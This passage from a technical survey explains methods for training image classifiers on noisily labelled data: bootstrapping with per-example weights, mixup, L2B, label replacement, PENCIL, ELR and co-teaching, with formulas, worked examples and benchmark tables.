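Here λ₁ and λ₂ are the shares of the two groups, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. Expectation–maximization finds the six numbers. The E-step computes each example's probability of belonging to the higher group:

γᵢ = λ₂ B(ℓᵢ; a₂, b₂) / [λ₁ B(ℓᵢ; a₁, b₁) + λ₂ B(ℓᵢ; a₂, b₂)]

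The M-step calculates the mean m and variance s² of the losses in each group, weighting each example by its membership in that group. It then sets a = m[m(1 − m)/s² − 1] and b = a(1 − m)/m, and sets each λ to the average membership in its group. Ten rounds were enough. The fit uses only one number per example, so most of the extra computation comes from the additional pass through the data.

The final γᵢ becomes the example's own-prediction weight αᵢ, which is one minus its clean probability. The hard loss for example i is otherwise unchanged:

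L = −Σₖ [(1 − αᵢ) yₖ + αᵢ rₖ] log pₖ

### Two pictures, two targets

For the two pictures above, suppose the largest loss in the training set is 4. Suppose also that the fit gives the lower group a share of 0.6 with a = 1 and b = 4, and the higher group a share of 0.4 with a = 4 and b = 2. The density is then 4(1 − ℓ)³ for the lower group and 20ℓ³(1 − ℓ) for the higher group.

| | Real cat | Mislabelled dog |
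|---|---|---|
| Prediction (cat, dog, truck) | (0.40, 0.45, 0.15) | (0.09, 0.80, 0.11) |
| Loss on the label "cat" | 0.92 | 2.41 |
| Scaled loss ℓ | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Lower group: 0.6 × 4(1 − ℓ)³ | 1.10 | 0.15 |
| Higher group: 0.4 × 20ℓ³(1 − ℓ) | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| α | 0.06 | 0.82 |
| Hard target | (0.94, 0.06, 0) | (0.18, 0.82, 0) |
| Soft target | (0.96, 0.03, 0.01) | (0.25, 0.66, 0.09) |

The cat keeps almost all of its label, even though the network currently ranks "dog" first. The dog's α is well above 0.5, the threshold for preserving a disagreement in hard bootstrapping.

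The weights need updating because training on the new targets changes the losses. Once the network fits the dog's target, it gives "cat" a probability of 0.18, and the loss falls from 2.41 to 1.71. With the old curves, α would then drop to about 0.45, and the wrong label would outweigh the network's prediction. Refitting moves the curves along with the losses. The exact timing mattered little in a test with 80% noise, where Arazo and colleagues refitted the mixture every five epochs instead of every epoch and lost no accuracy.

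A more serious limitation is that α depends only on the probability of the given label. If the network had split the dog picture's remaining probability almost evenly between dog and truck, α would still be 0.82, and the hard target would put all of that weight on whichever class was slightly more probable. The method can therefore detect a wrong label and replace it with another wrong one. *Is Your Noise Correction Noisy* (2023) proposes giving less weight to replacement labels when the network has little confidence in them.

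### Fixed and per-example weights compared

Arazo and colleagues tested the weights on CIFAR-10 with the network and symmetric noise of their fixed-weight runs. These are accuracies at the end of 120 epochs:

| Labels redrawn at random | Hard, α = 0.2 for all | Soft, α per example | Hard, α per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.8 | 93.4 | 92.9 |
| 20% | 81.4 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| 50% | 56.4 | 57.0 | 65.0 |
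| 80% | 25.7 | 27.8 | 64.2 |

Per-example weights improve the hard loss by more than 38 points at 80% noise, but barely help the soft loss. The stopped-gradient formula offers an explanation. When the soft target is treated as a constant, a high α only slows the learning of a wrong label. For the mislabelled dog, the soft loss still pushes the network towards "cat", at 18% of full strength. As the network learns the wrong label, its loss on that label falls, so the next fit lowers α and the push gets stronger. The hard loss, by contrast, can keep the network's answer from changing.

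Even the hard version memorized a good deal. At 50% noise it reached the same peak as the fixed-weight runs, presumably during the warm-up they all shared, and then fell almost 20 points. The learning-rate schedule may have contributed, since it cut the rate tenfold just as bootstrapping began, and lower rates make memorization easier.

### Mixup and a guard against predicting one class

To prevent this decline, Arazo and colleagues added mixup, which trains the network on blends of two examples. It draws a number δ between 0 and 1, and combines the images x and their losses in the same proportions:

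x = δ xₚ + (1 − δ) x_q

L = δ Lₚ + (1 − δ) L_q

The network receives only the blended image, and both losses are computed from its prediction for that blend. Each image is blended with a different one every time, so the network has no fixed input to associate with a wrong label. *mixup* (2017) is based on the hypothesis that blends of real examples are easier to learn than blends involving random labels. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, strong mixup gave lower test error than dropout, the regularizer that Arpit and colleagues had found most effective, and combining the two gave the lowest error.

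Arazo and colleagues drew δ from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 32, which keeps it close to 0.5. In the combined method, Lₚ and L_q are bootstrapping losses, each with its own α. Blending the cat and the dog from the example half and half gives a target of (0.56, 0.44, 0), whereas the labels alone would give (1, 0, 0). The network's prediction for a blended image does not show what it would predict for either original, so the method needs an extra pass through the network for the unblended images.

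When most labels are wrong, most targets come mainly from the network's own predictions, and it can reduce the loss simply by predicting the same class for everything. As a guard, Arazo and colleagues borrowed a penalty from Tanaka and colleagues:

R = Σₖ (1/K) log[(1/K) / p̄ₖ]

Here p̄ₖ is the average predicted probability of class k over a batch. With three classes, R is zero if the averages are equal, about 0.51 if they are (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), and grows without limit as any average approaches zero. This form assumes that all classes are equally common, which is true of CIFAR-10 but not of many real datasets.

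With mixup, training lasted 300 epochs and bootstrapping started after 105. The final accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Labels redrawn at random | Cross-entropy | Mixup alone | Mixup, soft, α per example | Mixup, hard, α per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.6 | 95.2 | 93.0 | 93.4 |
| 20% | 82.9 | 92.3 | 93.1 | 93.8 |
| 50% | 58.4 | 77.6 | 89.3 | 91.9 |
| 80% | 26.3 | 46.7 | 74.1 | 86.6 |

Mixup alone raises accuracy by about 20 points at 50% and 80% noise, but the network still memorizes wrong labels. At 80% noise, accuracy peaked at 71.6% and then fell to 46.7%. Mixup combined with hard bootstrapping finished within 0.2 points of its peak at every noise level.

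When Arazo and colleagues kept mixup but went back to α = 0.2 for every example, accuracy at 80% noise fell from 86.6% to 74.6%, so the per-example weights add 12 points. But 74.6% is still 28 points better than mixup alone, so the fixed weight, which did almost nothing in the earlier runs, is useful here. This fits the calculation that a small α can help a network that cannot memorize each example, since mixup makes memorizing harder. The penalty R may account for some of the 28 points, because the paper does not specify whether R was kept for this test.

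Better separation of right and wrong labels also improved accuracy. In the full method at 80% noise, a wrongly labelled example had a 98% chance of getting a higher α than a correctly labelled one. With a Gaussian mixture, the chance was 94% and test accuracy was 3.1 points lower.

At 90% noise, the method's accuracy peaked at 40.8% and ended at 9.9%, no better than guessing. Giving the image with the higher clean probability a larger share of each blend, and gradually sharpening soft targets into hard ones, raised the final accuracy to 68.7%. At 80% noise, however, the version with both changes was almost nine points worse than the original. The original's results also depended on how noise was counted. Its peak accuracy was 86.8% when 80% of the labels were redrawn at random, which left about 72% wrong, but only 46.3% when 80% were actually wrong.

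### When the loss is a poor guide

The mixture model always splits the examples into two groups, even when almost none of the labels are wrong. Some difficult but correctly labelled examples therefore fall into the higher-loss group, and the network's prediction replaces their label. On CIFAR-100 without added noise, the full method finished at 66.2% accuracy, compared with 74.4% for mixup alone.

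Realistic errors cause the opposite problem, because wrong labels can have low losses. On Clothing1M, where sellers tend to confuse similar garments, Arazo and colleagues reached just over 71% accuracy, compared with over 69% for cross-entropy and 72.23% for Tanaka and colleagues' method. They started from a network already trained on ImageNet and found that it fit the wrong labels after a single epoch of fine-tuning, which left little difference in loss for the mixture to separate. They attributed this to the structure of the noise and the small learning rate.

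The same group examined this further in *Towards Robust Learning with Different Label Noise Distributions* (Ortego, Arazo and colleagues, 2019). On 100 ImageNet classes, the losses of correct and wrong labels were easier to tell apart with 80% uniform noise than with 50% noise concentrated on similar classes. To improve the separation, they trained the network on its own predictions for a while before measuring the loss against the original labels. The network's predictions still mostly matched the original labels for correctly labelled examples but not for mislabelled ones, and a beta mixture fitted to these losses separated the two groups much better.

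Another option is to replace the current loss with a record of the whole training run. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization*, count the epochs in which the network's top class differed from the given label, and fit a beta mixture to these counts. A count never goes down, so late memorization cannot erase early disagreement. They compared the two measures on CIFAR-100 with 40% instance-dependent noise, using a pretrained network. When they extended the initial training from one epoch to eight, final accuracy fell from 78.2% to 68.8% with loss-based weights, but only from 82.7% to 81.5% with counts. With 60% symmetric noise, the loss did about as well as the counts for the first two epochs, so its main weakness is that it requires knowing when to stop the initial training.

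### Learning the weights from trusted labels

Zhou and colleagues' method, Learning to Bootstrap (L2B), avoids the assumption that a high loss means a wrong label. It requires a small set of examples with trusted labels, and chooses the weights that most reduce the loss on that set. Each training example has two weights, gᵢ for its given label and qᵢ for the network's top class:

Lᵢ = gᵢ × (cross-entropy with the given label) + qᵢ × (cross-entropy with the top class)

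If gᵢ + qᵢ = 1, this is hard bootstrapping with α = qᵢ. L2B drops that condition, so the weights control both the mixture, qᵢ/(gᵢ + qᵢ), and the example's total weight, gᵢ + qᵢ.

At each step, the algorithm draws one batch of training examples and one of trusted examples. For each candidate label of each training example, it computes the dot product ∇G · ∇ℓ, where G is the loss on the trusted examples, ℓ is the training example's loss on that label, and both gradients are with respect to the network's parameters. A positive value means that a small update towards that label would reduce G. The algorithm sets negative values to zero, scales the rest to sum to one over the batch, and uses the results as weights in the actual update.

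Suppose the dot products for the real cat are 2 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", and those for the mislabelled dog are −2 and 3. If these two pictures were the whole batch, the weights would be 0.4 on "cat" for the first and 0.6 on "dog" for the second. An example whose dot products are both negative drops out of the update, which cannot happen in ordinary bootstrapping.

The following are accuracies at each method's best epoch, with symmetric noise:

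| Dataset | Fixed α = 0.2, 20% noise | L2B, 20% noise | Fixed α = 0.2, 50% noise | L2B, 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.2 | 92.2 | 79.2 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.8 | 71.8 | 45.8 | 64.5 |
| Skin lesions | 80.8 | 81.1 | 74.8 | 76.8 |

L2B has an advantage in this comparison because it uses trusted labels and fixed bootstrapping does not. Access to trusted labels does not explain the whole gain, because another method that used trusted data to correct the loss reached 57.9% on CIFAR-100 at 50% noise, 6.6 points below L2B.

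Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the method, here on CIFAR-100 with 40% noise:

| Training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 49.2 |
| Own predictions only (g = 0) | 47.1 |
| Given labels only (q = 0) | 57.5 |
| Both, with g + q = 1 for each example | 59.1 |
| Both, without that condition | 67.3 |

A network trained only on its own predictions does worse than one trained with cross-entropy, a clear case of confirmation bias. Learning the mixture while weighting every example equally gives 59.1%, compared with 50.2% for a fixed α. Letting each example's total weight vary adds another eight points. Much of L2B's advantage therefore comes from its ability to ignore an example when neither the label nor the network's prediction is useful.

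The main drawback is the need for trusted data. Zhou and colleagues used 1,000 trusted images for each CIFAR dataset, 640 for the skin lesions and about 14,000 for Clothing1M. On CIFAR-100 that is ten images per class, and the same rate would require 10,000 carefully checked labels for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) identifies the need for more trusted data as the number of classes grows as a general weakness of such methods. In medicine, where wrong labels often reflect disagreement between doctors, it may not be clear whose labels to trust.

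Another objection, from Ortego and colleagues, is that anyone who has clean labels can train on them directly and treat the rest of the data as unlabelled, which they expect to work better. Trusted labels may also be less necessary than L2B assumes. Ghosh and Lan (2021), in *Do We Really Need Gold Samples for Sample Weighting Under Label Noise?*, show analytically that a related method, which learns a weight for each example, can do without them. Zhou and colleagues suggest replacing the trusted set with a subset of the training data with pseudo-labels, but leave open how to choose the subset and how much accuracy would be lost.

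## Replacing the labels during training

Bootstrapping can reduce a given label's weight, but it keeps the label in the data and normally uses it in the loss until the end of training. Tanaka and colleagues instead replace every label with the network's own prediction partway through training, keep updating these new labels, and finally train a fresh network on them. Because the given labels no longer constrain the predictions, the method needs other safeguards against settling on a useless solution.

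### Labels as variables

Ordinary training looks for the network parameters θ that minimize the loss on fixed labels. Tanaka and colleagues minimize over the labels as well. Let tᵢ be the current label of example i, which starts out as the given label, and let pᵢ be the network's prediction. They minimize the following over θ and all the tᵢ:

L = L_c + λp L_p + λe L_e

L_c = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ tᵢₖ log(tᵢₖ / pᵢₖ)

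L_c is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between label and prediction, which is zero when the two are identical. For fixed labels it differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so its gradient with respect to the logits is still pₖ − tₖ. L_p and L_e are regularizers, explained below, and their weights are written α and β in the paper.

The method assumes that a high learning rate stops the network from fitting wrong labels, so their loss stays high. Changing the labels to reduce the loss should then mostly change the wrong ones. On CIFAR-10 the procedure is:

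1. Train on the given labels at a high, constant learning rate until epoch 70.
2. After each further epoch, replace all the labels using the network's predictions. Continue until epoch 200.
3. Keep the labels but discard the network. Train a new one from random weights for 120 epochs, using only L_c and a learning rate that starts at 0.2 and drops tenfold twice.

The replacement in step 2 needs no search, because L_c is the only part of the loss that depends on the labels. The best one-hot label is the class the network ranks first (the hard update), and the best soft label is the prediction itself (the soft update). For a prediction of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), the hard update gives (0, 1, 0) and the soft update gives (0.1, 0.7, 0.2), regardless of the given label. The low learning rates at the end of step 3 would normally encourage memorization, but by then far fewer labels are wrong.

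In bootstrapping terms, α jumps from 0 to 1 at epoch 70. With Reed and colleagues' α = 0.2, a wrong label makes up 80% of the target throughout training, and Tanaka and colleagues blame this lasting influence for poor results at high noise rates. In their method, the given labels affect later training only through what the network has already learned from them. The drawback is that the method also discards correct labels. This did little harm on CIFAR-10 without added noise, since 99.9% of the final labels were still correct.

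### Two ways the bare objective fails

With L_c alone, a network could predict "cat" with certainty for every image, and the procedure could relabel every image "cat". The loss would be zero. To rule this out, L_p compares the network's average prediction p̄ with the known share πₖ of each class:

L_p = Σₖ πₖ log(πₖ / p̄ₖ)

Arazo and colleagues' penalty is the special case of L_p in which all classes are equally common. L_p constrains only the class totals, so if cats and dogs were equally common, a network that labeled every cat a dog and every dog a cat would incur no penalty.

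The average should cover the whole training set, but to save computation the algorithm averages over only the current batch. This works with ten classes and batches of 128 images, because almost every batch contains all the classes. With 100 equally common classes, about 28 would be missing from a typical batch, and with 1,000 classes at least 872 would be. A network that classified such a batch perfectly and with certainty would have p̄ₖ = 0 for the missing classes and an infinite penalty, so the term would push it to predict absent classes. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation cannot handle many classes or extreme imbalance.

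Soft labels cause a different failure. Once the label equals the prediction, the gradient pₖ − tₖ is zero and training stalls. L_e, the average entropy of the predictions, provides a nonzero gradient so that training can continue. When the label and prediction are both (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) and λe = 0.8, L_e contributes a gradient of (0.12, −0.25, 0.13), which makes class 2 more probable. The next label update copies this sharper prediction into the label, so the label can become nearly one-hot over many epochs.

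The entropy term raises the probability of the leading class whether or not that class is correct, so setting its weight λe too high can badly reduce accuracy. With 70% symmetric noise, validation accuracy was 82.0% at λe = 0.05 and 85.5% at 0.8, but only 30.3% at 2.0. With 30% noise, a weight of 2.0 lowered accuracy by less than a point. The results were much less sensitive to λp, varying by only half a point between 0.1 and 2.0 at 70% noise.

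### When to start, and how to update

The time at which replacement begins matters a great deal if it is too early. These are validation accuracies:

| First epoch with label updates | 0 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% symmetric noise | 38.0 | 84.7 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 85.6 |
| 40% asymmetric noise | 58.4 | 90.3 | 91.3 | 91.4 | 91.6 |

Replacing labels from the start of training overwrites the given labels with nearly arbitrary guesses and loses the information they held. Starting late does no harm because the high learning rate keeps the model from memorizing the given labels in the meantime. The best learning rate increased with the noise, from 0.01 on clean labels to 0.12 at 90% noise. At 70% noise, accuracy was 79.5% with a rate of 0.005, 85.5% with 0.08 and 83.8% with 0.2.

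Predictions fluctuate from epoch to epoch at such rates, so Tanaka and colleagues set each new label to the average prediction over the past ten epochs. They found that this prevented some wrong updates, much as averaging several networks would. On Clothing1M the first stage lasted only ten epochs, so they began replacing labels at the first epoch and averaged over all past epochs.

They chose soft updates after comparing them with hard ones in a 1,500-epoch run at 70% noise. The hard versions replaced either all the labels at each epoch or only the 50, 500 or 5,000 that differed most from the predictions. The best of these, with 500 replacements, ended with 85.9% correct labels and a test accuracy of 85.7% after retraining. The soft version reached 86.0% on both measures and converged faster. The 0.3-point difference in test accuracy is weak evidence, but Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026),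 in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, found a larger difference with another correction method. A vision-language model had labelled their aerial photographs, 35.9% of them wrongly. Hard updates reduced the error rate to 28.7%, and soft updates to 21.2%. Soft labels can preserve the network's uncertainty, which hard updates discard by giving doubtful and confident guesses the same weight.

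### How many labels it recovers

Tanaka and colleagues drew the replacement labels from all ten classes, so the share of correct labels at the start follows from the noise rate. The other columns are their results on the CIFAR-10 training images:

| Labels redrawn at random | Given labels correct (%) | Predictions correct after ordinary training (%) | Labels correct after replacement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
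| 10% | 91 | 91.1 | 98.1 |
| 30% | 73 | 74.6 | 95.1 |
| 50% | 55 | 57.6 | 91.8 |
| 70% | 37 | 39.6 | 86.4 |
| 90% | 19 | 21.7 | 58.3 |

The ordinary network's final predictions are barely more accurate than the given labels because it has memorized them. At its best epoch, however, it classified 88.2% of the images correctly at 50% noise and 80.1% at 70%, so most of the improvement over the given labels comes from early learning. Replacing the labels adds four to six percentage points at these noise levels and preserves the earlier gain even if training isn't stopped at the right moment.

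The asymmetric noise changes labels in only five of the ten classes, so a nominal rate of 40% leaves 80% of all labels correct. Replacement raised this to 95.2%. A nominal rate of 50% is the limit for early learning when errors go to a single other class, and at that rate the method ended with 88.1% of labels correct.

The probability in a soft label gives some indication of whether it is right. After replacement at 70% symmetric noise, the 45,000 labels divided as follows:

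| Highest probability in the new label | Number of labels | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.99 | 27,591 | 97.5 |
| 0.95–0.99 | 7,368 | 82.2 |
| 0.90–0.95 | 3,351 | 70.6 |
| Below 0.90 | 6,690 | 53.3 |

The labels are overconfident, since those with a probability between 0.95 and 0.99 are right only 82% of the time. About 690 labels with a probability above 0.99 are wrong, and further training on them would mostly reinforce the mistakes.

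A more basic limitation is that a high learning rate does not prevent a network from fitting label errors that follow easily learned visual patterns. In one experiment, they grouped the CIFAR-10 images using features from a network trained on ImageNet, and used the groups as labels, which were 62.5% accurate. The training loss was lower than with 30% symmetric noise, even though more labels were wrong, and the method did not correct the errors adequately.

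### PENCIL: small steps instead of overwriting

Yi and Wu (2019), in *Probabilistic End-to-end Noise Correction for Learning with Noisy Labels*, proposed a method called PENCIL that adjusts labels gradually by gradient descent. Each example has a vector of scores u, and its current label is t = softmax(u). The scores start at 10 for the given class and 0 for the others, so t is almost one-hot. For each example, the loss is

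L = (1/K) Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / tₖ) − λo Σₖ yₖ log tₖ + (λe/K) × entropy of p

The first term is the KL divergence with the label and prediction swapped. The second, the compatibility loss, keeps the current label close to the given label y. The third is Tanaka and colleagues' entropy term. The loss has no class-prior term.

The swap matters because of how the loss changes the scores. Yi, Wang and Wu (2022), in *PENCIL*, an extended version of the paper, derive the gradient of each form of the divergence with respect to the scores:

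- Swapped: tₖ − pₖ
- Ordinary: tₖ [log(tₖ / pₖ) − D], where D is the ordinary divergence

In the ordinary form, the factor tₖ makes the gradient almost zero for any class that the label currently excludes, so a true class that is excluded would have almost no chance of re-entering the label. Suppose the given label is class 1 and the prediction is (0.1, 0.7, 0.2). The initial label gives class 2 a probability of about 0.00005, so the gradient on class 2's score is about −0.0005 in the ordinary form and −0.7 in the swapped form.

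On the CIFAR datasets, training begins with 70 epochs of cross-entropy at a high learning rate. The next 130 epochs update the network and the labels together. For the last 120 epochs, the labels stay fixed and the learning rate falls. Yi and Wu continue with the same network in this stage, unlike Tanaka and colleagues. With 70% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the number of correct labels rose from about 16,000 to about 39,000 out of 45,000 (87%), about the same share as Tanaka and colleagues achieved.

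The printed loss does not explain this recovery. On CIFAR-10, 1/K and λo are both 0.1, so the gradient on the scores is 0.1 × (2t − p − y), which is zero at t = (p + y)/2. The given class then has a probability of at least one half, so a wrong label could never change its top class. The experiment code presumably gives the compatibility loss less weight than the formula does. Anyone implementing PENCIL from the paper should check that labels can change class.

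PENCIL's practical advantage is that it does not need to know how common each class is. Yi and Wu reran Tanaka and colleagues' method without that information:

| Final test accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | 70% symmetric | 90% symmetric | 50% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanaka and colleagues, as published | 86.0 | 58.3 | 84.7 |
| Yi and Wu's rerun without class shares | 84.6 | 53.5 | 68.4 |
| PENCIL | 87.2 | 60.8 | 80.1 |

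Knowing the class proportions seems to matter most under heavy noise, especially asymmetric noise, which makes some labels more common than others. Some of the gap may come from differences between the two implementations.

With one group of settings for all of CIFAR-100, PENCIL failed outright at 80% symmetric noise. Yi and Wu attribute this to there being too few correct labels to start the correction. The extended version also repeats the whole correction process, starting each round from the improved network. It resets the labels to the given ones each round because mistakes in the corrected labels could otherwise accumulate.

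### Early-Learning Regularization: keeping the labels but resisting them

Liu and colleagues leave the given labels in place and add a term that opposes them where they contradict the network's earlier predictions. Early-Learning Regularization (ELR) keeps a running average p̃ of the predictions for each example:

p̃ ← μ p̃ + (1 − μ) p

L = −Σₖ yₖ log pₖ + λ log(1 − Σₖ pₖ p̃ₖ)

The sum in the second term is large when the current prediction and the average favor the same class, so minimizing the loss keeps them in agreement. The average starts at zero, so the term has no effect at first and needs no separate warm-up period. With μ = 0.7, the average has 30% of its full weight after one epoch and 83% after five.

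A more obvious choice would be to add λ times the cross-entropy with p̃ as a second target. This is equivalent to soft bootstrapping with α = λ/(1 + λ) and averaged predictions, apart from a larger step size. Liu and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise. Larger values of λ delayed memorization but did not prevent it, and the network also fitted its early mistakes. As the network's predictions move towards the given label, their average follows, so the added term eventually stops resisting memorization.

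The difference shows up in the gradients. Taking p̃ as a constant, ELR adds λgₖ to the usual pₖ − yₖ, with

gₖ = pₖ (S − p̃ₖ) / (1 − S), where S = Σⱼ pⱼ p̃ⱼ

The table shows this applied with λ = 3 to two pictures labelled "cat". One shows a dog, with a prediction of (0.1, 0.7, 0.2) for cat, dog and truck, and an average of (0.05, 0.9, 0.05). The other shows a cat, with a prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and an average of (0.95, 0.025, 0.025).

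| Gradient on the logits | Mislabelled dog | Real cat |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (−0.90, 0.70, 0.20) | (−0.02, 0.01, 0.01) |
| With the average as a second target | (−0.75, 0.10, 0.65) | (0.07, −0.04, −0.04) |
| ELR | (−0.40, −0.81, 1.21) | (−0.81, 0.41, 0.41) |

For the dog, ELR raises the dog logit more than the cat logit, so the network's prediction does not change. For the cat, the cross-entropy gradient is almost zero, and the second target lowers the cat logit because the average lags behind the network's growing confidence. ELR still raises the cat logit, with a gradient about 40 times as large as that of cross-entropy. These two effects address both parts of Liu and colleagues' account of memorization, in which correctly labelled examples lose their influence while mislabelled ones gain it.

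Both the extra term and the averaging are necessary. When the network was trained with cross-entropy alone, its average predictions eventually matched the wrong labels. When the term used the current prediction instead of the average, accuracy at 60% noise was 38%, compared with about 86% for the full method. A likely reason is that the term then acts at full strength from the first epoch and reinforces the network's initial predictions.

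The best settings were λ = 3 and μ = 0.7 for CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise, λ = 1 and μ = 0.9 for CIFAR-10 with asymmetric noise, and λ = 7 and μ = 0.9 for CIFAR-100. An extended version, ELR+, adds mixup, averages the network's weights over time, and trains two networks that supply each other's averaged predictions. Together, these additions raised accuracy from 72.5% to 88.6% on CIFAR-10 with 80% symmetric noise. Adding only mixup raised it to 81.4%, the largest gain from any single addition.

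Researchers still adapt ELR to new tasks. *Noise-Adaptive Regularization for Robust Multi-Label Remote Sensing Image Classification* (2026) applies it to remote-sensing images that each have several labels, and *DELTA* (2025) uses a similar gradient correction to train generative diffusion models.

### When early predictions repeat the errors

All three methods assume that the network predicts the correct class for many mislabelled examples before it fits their wrong labels. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that networks trained on arithmetic tasks fitted wrong labels before correct ones, and that a small network trained on MNIST behaved similarly. Both experiments used the whole training set for each update, which is unusual in practice, so the results show exceptions to the assumption but do not refute it in general.

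Realistic errors are a bigger concern. Nguyen and colleagues tested SELC, a method that gradually blends a network's early predictions into the labels, on labels produced by language models. SELC left the label error rate at 19.0% on a set of news articles and raised it slightly, from 40.0% to 40.4%, on a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers. Their own method, which estimates a transition matrix and waits for the training loss to stabilize before changing any labels, reduced these rates to 16.3% and 35.9%, though most of the errors remained.

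*Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) identifies a related weakness in methods that use a single score to divide the target between the given label and the prediction. Lowering the label's weight automatically raises the prediction's weight, even though both may be wrong once the network has fitted the noise. On CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors, a high clean probability did not guarantee a correct prediction. The paper proposes judging the reliability of the label and the prediction separately.

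Another safeguard is to check corrections against trusted data. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) uses a small clean set to help train a correction function, and updates the labels every five epochs after a 40-epoch warm-up. The method's accuracy stayed stable late in training, while the accuracy of competing methods declined. But like L2B, it requires labels that someone has already checked.

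## Training only on examples that look correctly labelled

A method can also leave out examples with doubtful labels, as L2B can when neither the label nor the prediction is useful. Small-loss selection treats the examples with the lowest current loss as correctly labelled, trains on them with their given labels, and ignores the rest. It relies on early learning to give most wrongly labelled examples a high loss.

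### How a network reinforces its own selections

Small-loss selection can suffer from confirmation bias even though it never uses a prediction as a target, because the network's predictions determine which labels it trains on. Suppose a dog labelled "cat" has a low loss early in training. The network trains on it, which lowers its loss further and makes it more likely to be selected again. Meanwhile, a correctly labelled cat in an odd pose has a high loss, so the network doesn't train on it, and its loss can fall only if what the network learns from other cats carries over to it.

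*Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) identifies this build-up of errors as the weakness of an earlier method, MentorNet. MentorNet trains an extra network in advance to choose examples for the main one. Without correctly labelled data to train the extra network, MentorNet has to use a fixed rule, such as choosing the examples with the lowest loss. In this "self-paced" version, the main network in effect selects its own training data.

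### Co-teaching

Han and colleagues' remedy is to train two networks, A and B, which have the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each mini-batch (128 images in their experiments), co-teaching takes three steps:

1. Both networks compute the loss of every example on its given label.
2. Each network selects the share R of examples with the lowest losses.
3. A trains on the examples that B selected, and B trains on those that A selected.

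Because the networks start from different weights, they should make different early mistakes. An example whose wrong label A has fit may still have a high loss under B, in which case B does not select it for A to train on.

The share they keep depends on the epoch T:

R(T) = 1 − τ × min(T/Tₖ, 1)

Here τ is the final share dropped, and Tₖ is the epoch at which the method reaches it. Han and colleagues used Tₖ = 10 and set τ to the noise rate, which they assumed was known. With 50% noise, the method drops a quarter of each batch at epoch 5 and half from epoch 10 onwards. It keeps almost everything at first because the networks have not yet started to memorize wrong labels.

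### One mini-batch of eight

Suppose the noise rate is 25% and training has passed epoch 10, so each network keeps six of these eight pictures. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Picture | True class | Given label | Loss under A (top class) | Loss under B (top class) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cat | Cat | 0.05 (cat) | 0.08 (cat) |
| 2 | Dog | Dog | 0.10 (dog) | 0.07 (dog) |
| 3 | Truck | Truck | 0.02 (truck) | 0.04 (truck) |
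| 4 | Cat | Cat | 0.22 (cat) | 0.30 (cat) |
| 5 | Dog | Dog | 0.35 (dog) | 0.25 (dog) |
| 6 | Cat, odd pose | Cat | 1.60 (dog) | 0.90 (cat) |
| 7 | Dog | Cat | 0.70 (cat) | 2.10 (dog) |
| 8 | Truck | Dog | 2.80 (truck) | 2.50 (truck) |

A selects pictures 1–5 and picture 7, which is wrongly labelled. B selects pictures 1–6, which are all correctly labelled. If A trained on its own selection, it would reinforce its mistake on picture 7 and learn nothing from picture 6. The exchange corrects both errors because A trains on B's selection instead.

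The drawback of the exchange is that B now has to train on picture 7. B gives "cat" a probability of only 0.12, so the wrong label raises B's cat logit with a strength of 0.88, compared with 0.50 if A had trained on it. Han and colleagues expect B to resist such errors because networks learn correct labels first. A should also stop selecting picture 7 if training on B's selections raises A's loss on it. But if both networks had given picture 7 a low loss, both would have trained on it with or without the exchange.

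### How much to drop

Han and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on τ by setting it to various multiples of the true noise rate. In the last row, the noise is "pair" noise, in which all the errors in a class go to one other class. These are test accuracies on MNIST:

| Noise | 0.5 × | 0.75 × | 1 × | 1.25 × | 1.5 × |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 94.9 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 98.9 | 99.4 |
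| 50% symmetric | 75.9 | 82.0 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 79.4 |
| 45% pair | 66.7 | 77.9 | 87.6 | 97.9 | 69.5 |

Underestimating the noise rate lowers accuracy a lot when many labels are wrong. Dropping a somewhat larger share of examples than the noise rate works better than matching it, because the ranking is imperfect and a larger cut removes more of the remaining errors. At heavy noise, however, the best drop rate is close to the point where accuracy falls steeply. The timing matters much less, since accuracy changed by less than a point whether training reached the full drop rate after 5, 10 or 15 epochs.

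Han and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy at 1.5 times the noise rate to a lack of training data. This seems unlikely to be the full explanation, since at 50% noise the networks would still train on a quarter of each batch, and MNIST has 60,000 training images. The networks may also have stopped selecting some digits altogether. Losing two or three of the ten classes would give accuracies of about 80% or 70%, close to the results in the table, but the paper does not report accuracy by class.

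A fixed share also assumes that every batch has the same proportion of wrong labels, which Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) criticize in *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*. With 25% noise, about a third of random batches of eight contain three or more wrong labels. Dropping two examples from such a batch leaves at least one wrong label, even if the ranking is perfect. In a batch of 128 with 50% noise, the number of wrong labels typically differs from 64 by five or six. Methods based on mixture models of the loss avoid this problem by ranking the whole dataset at once, but this requires an extra pass through the data.

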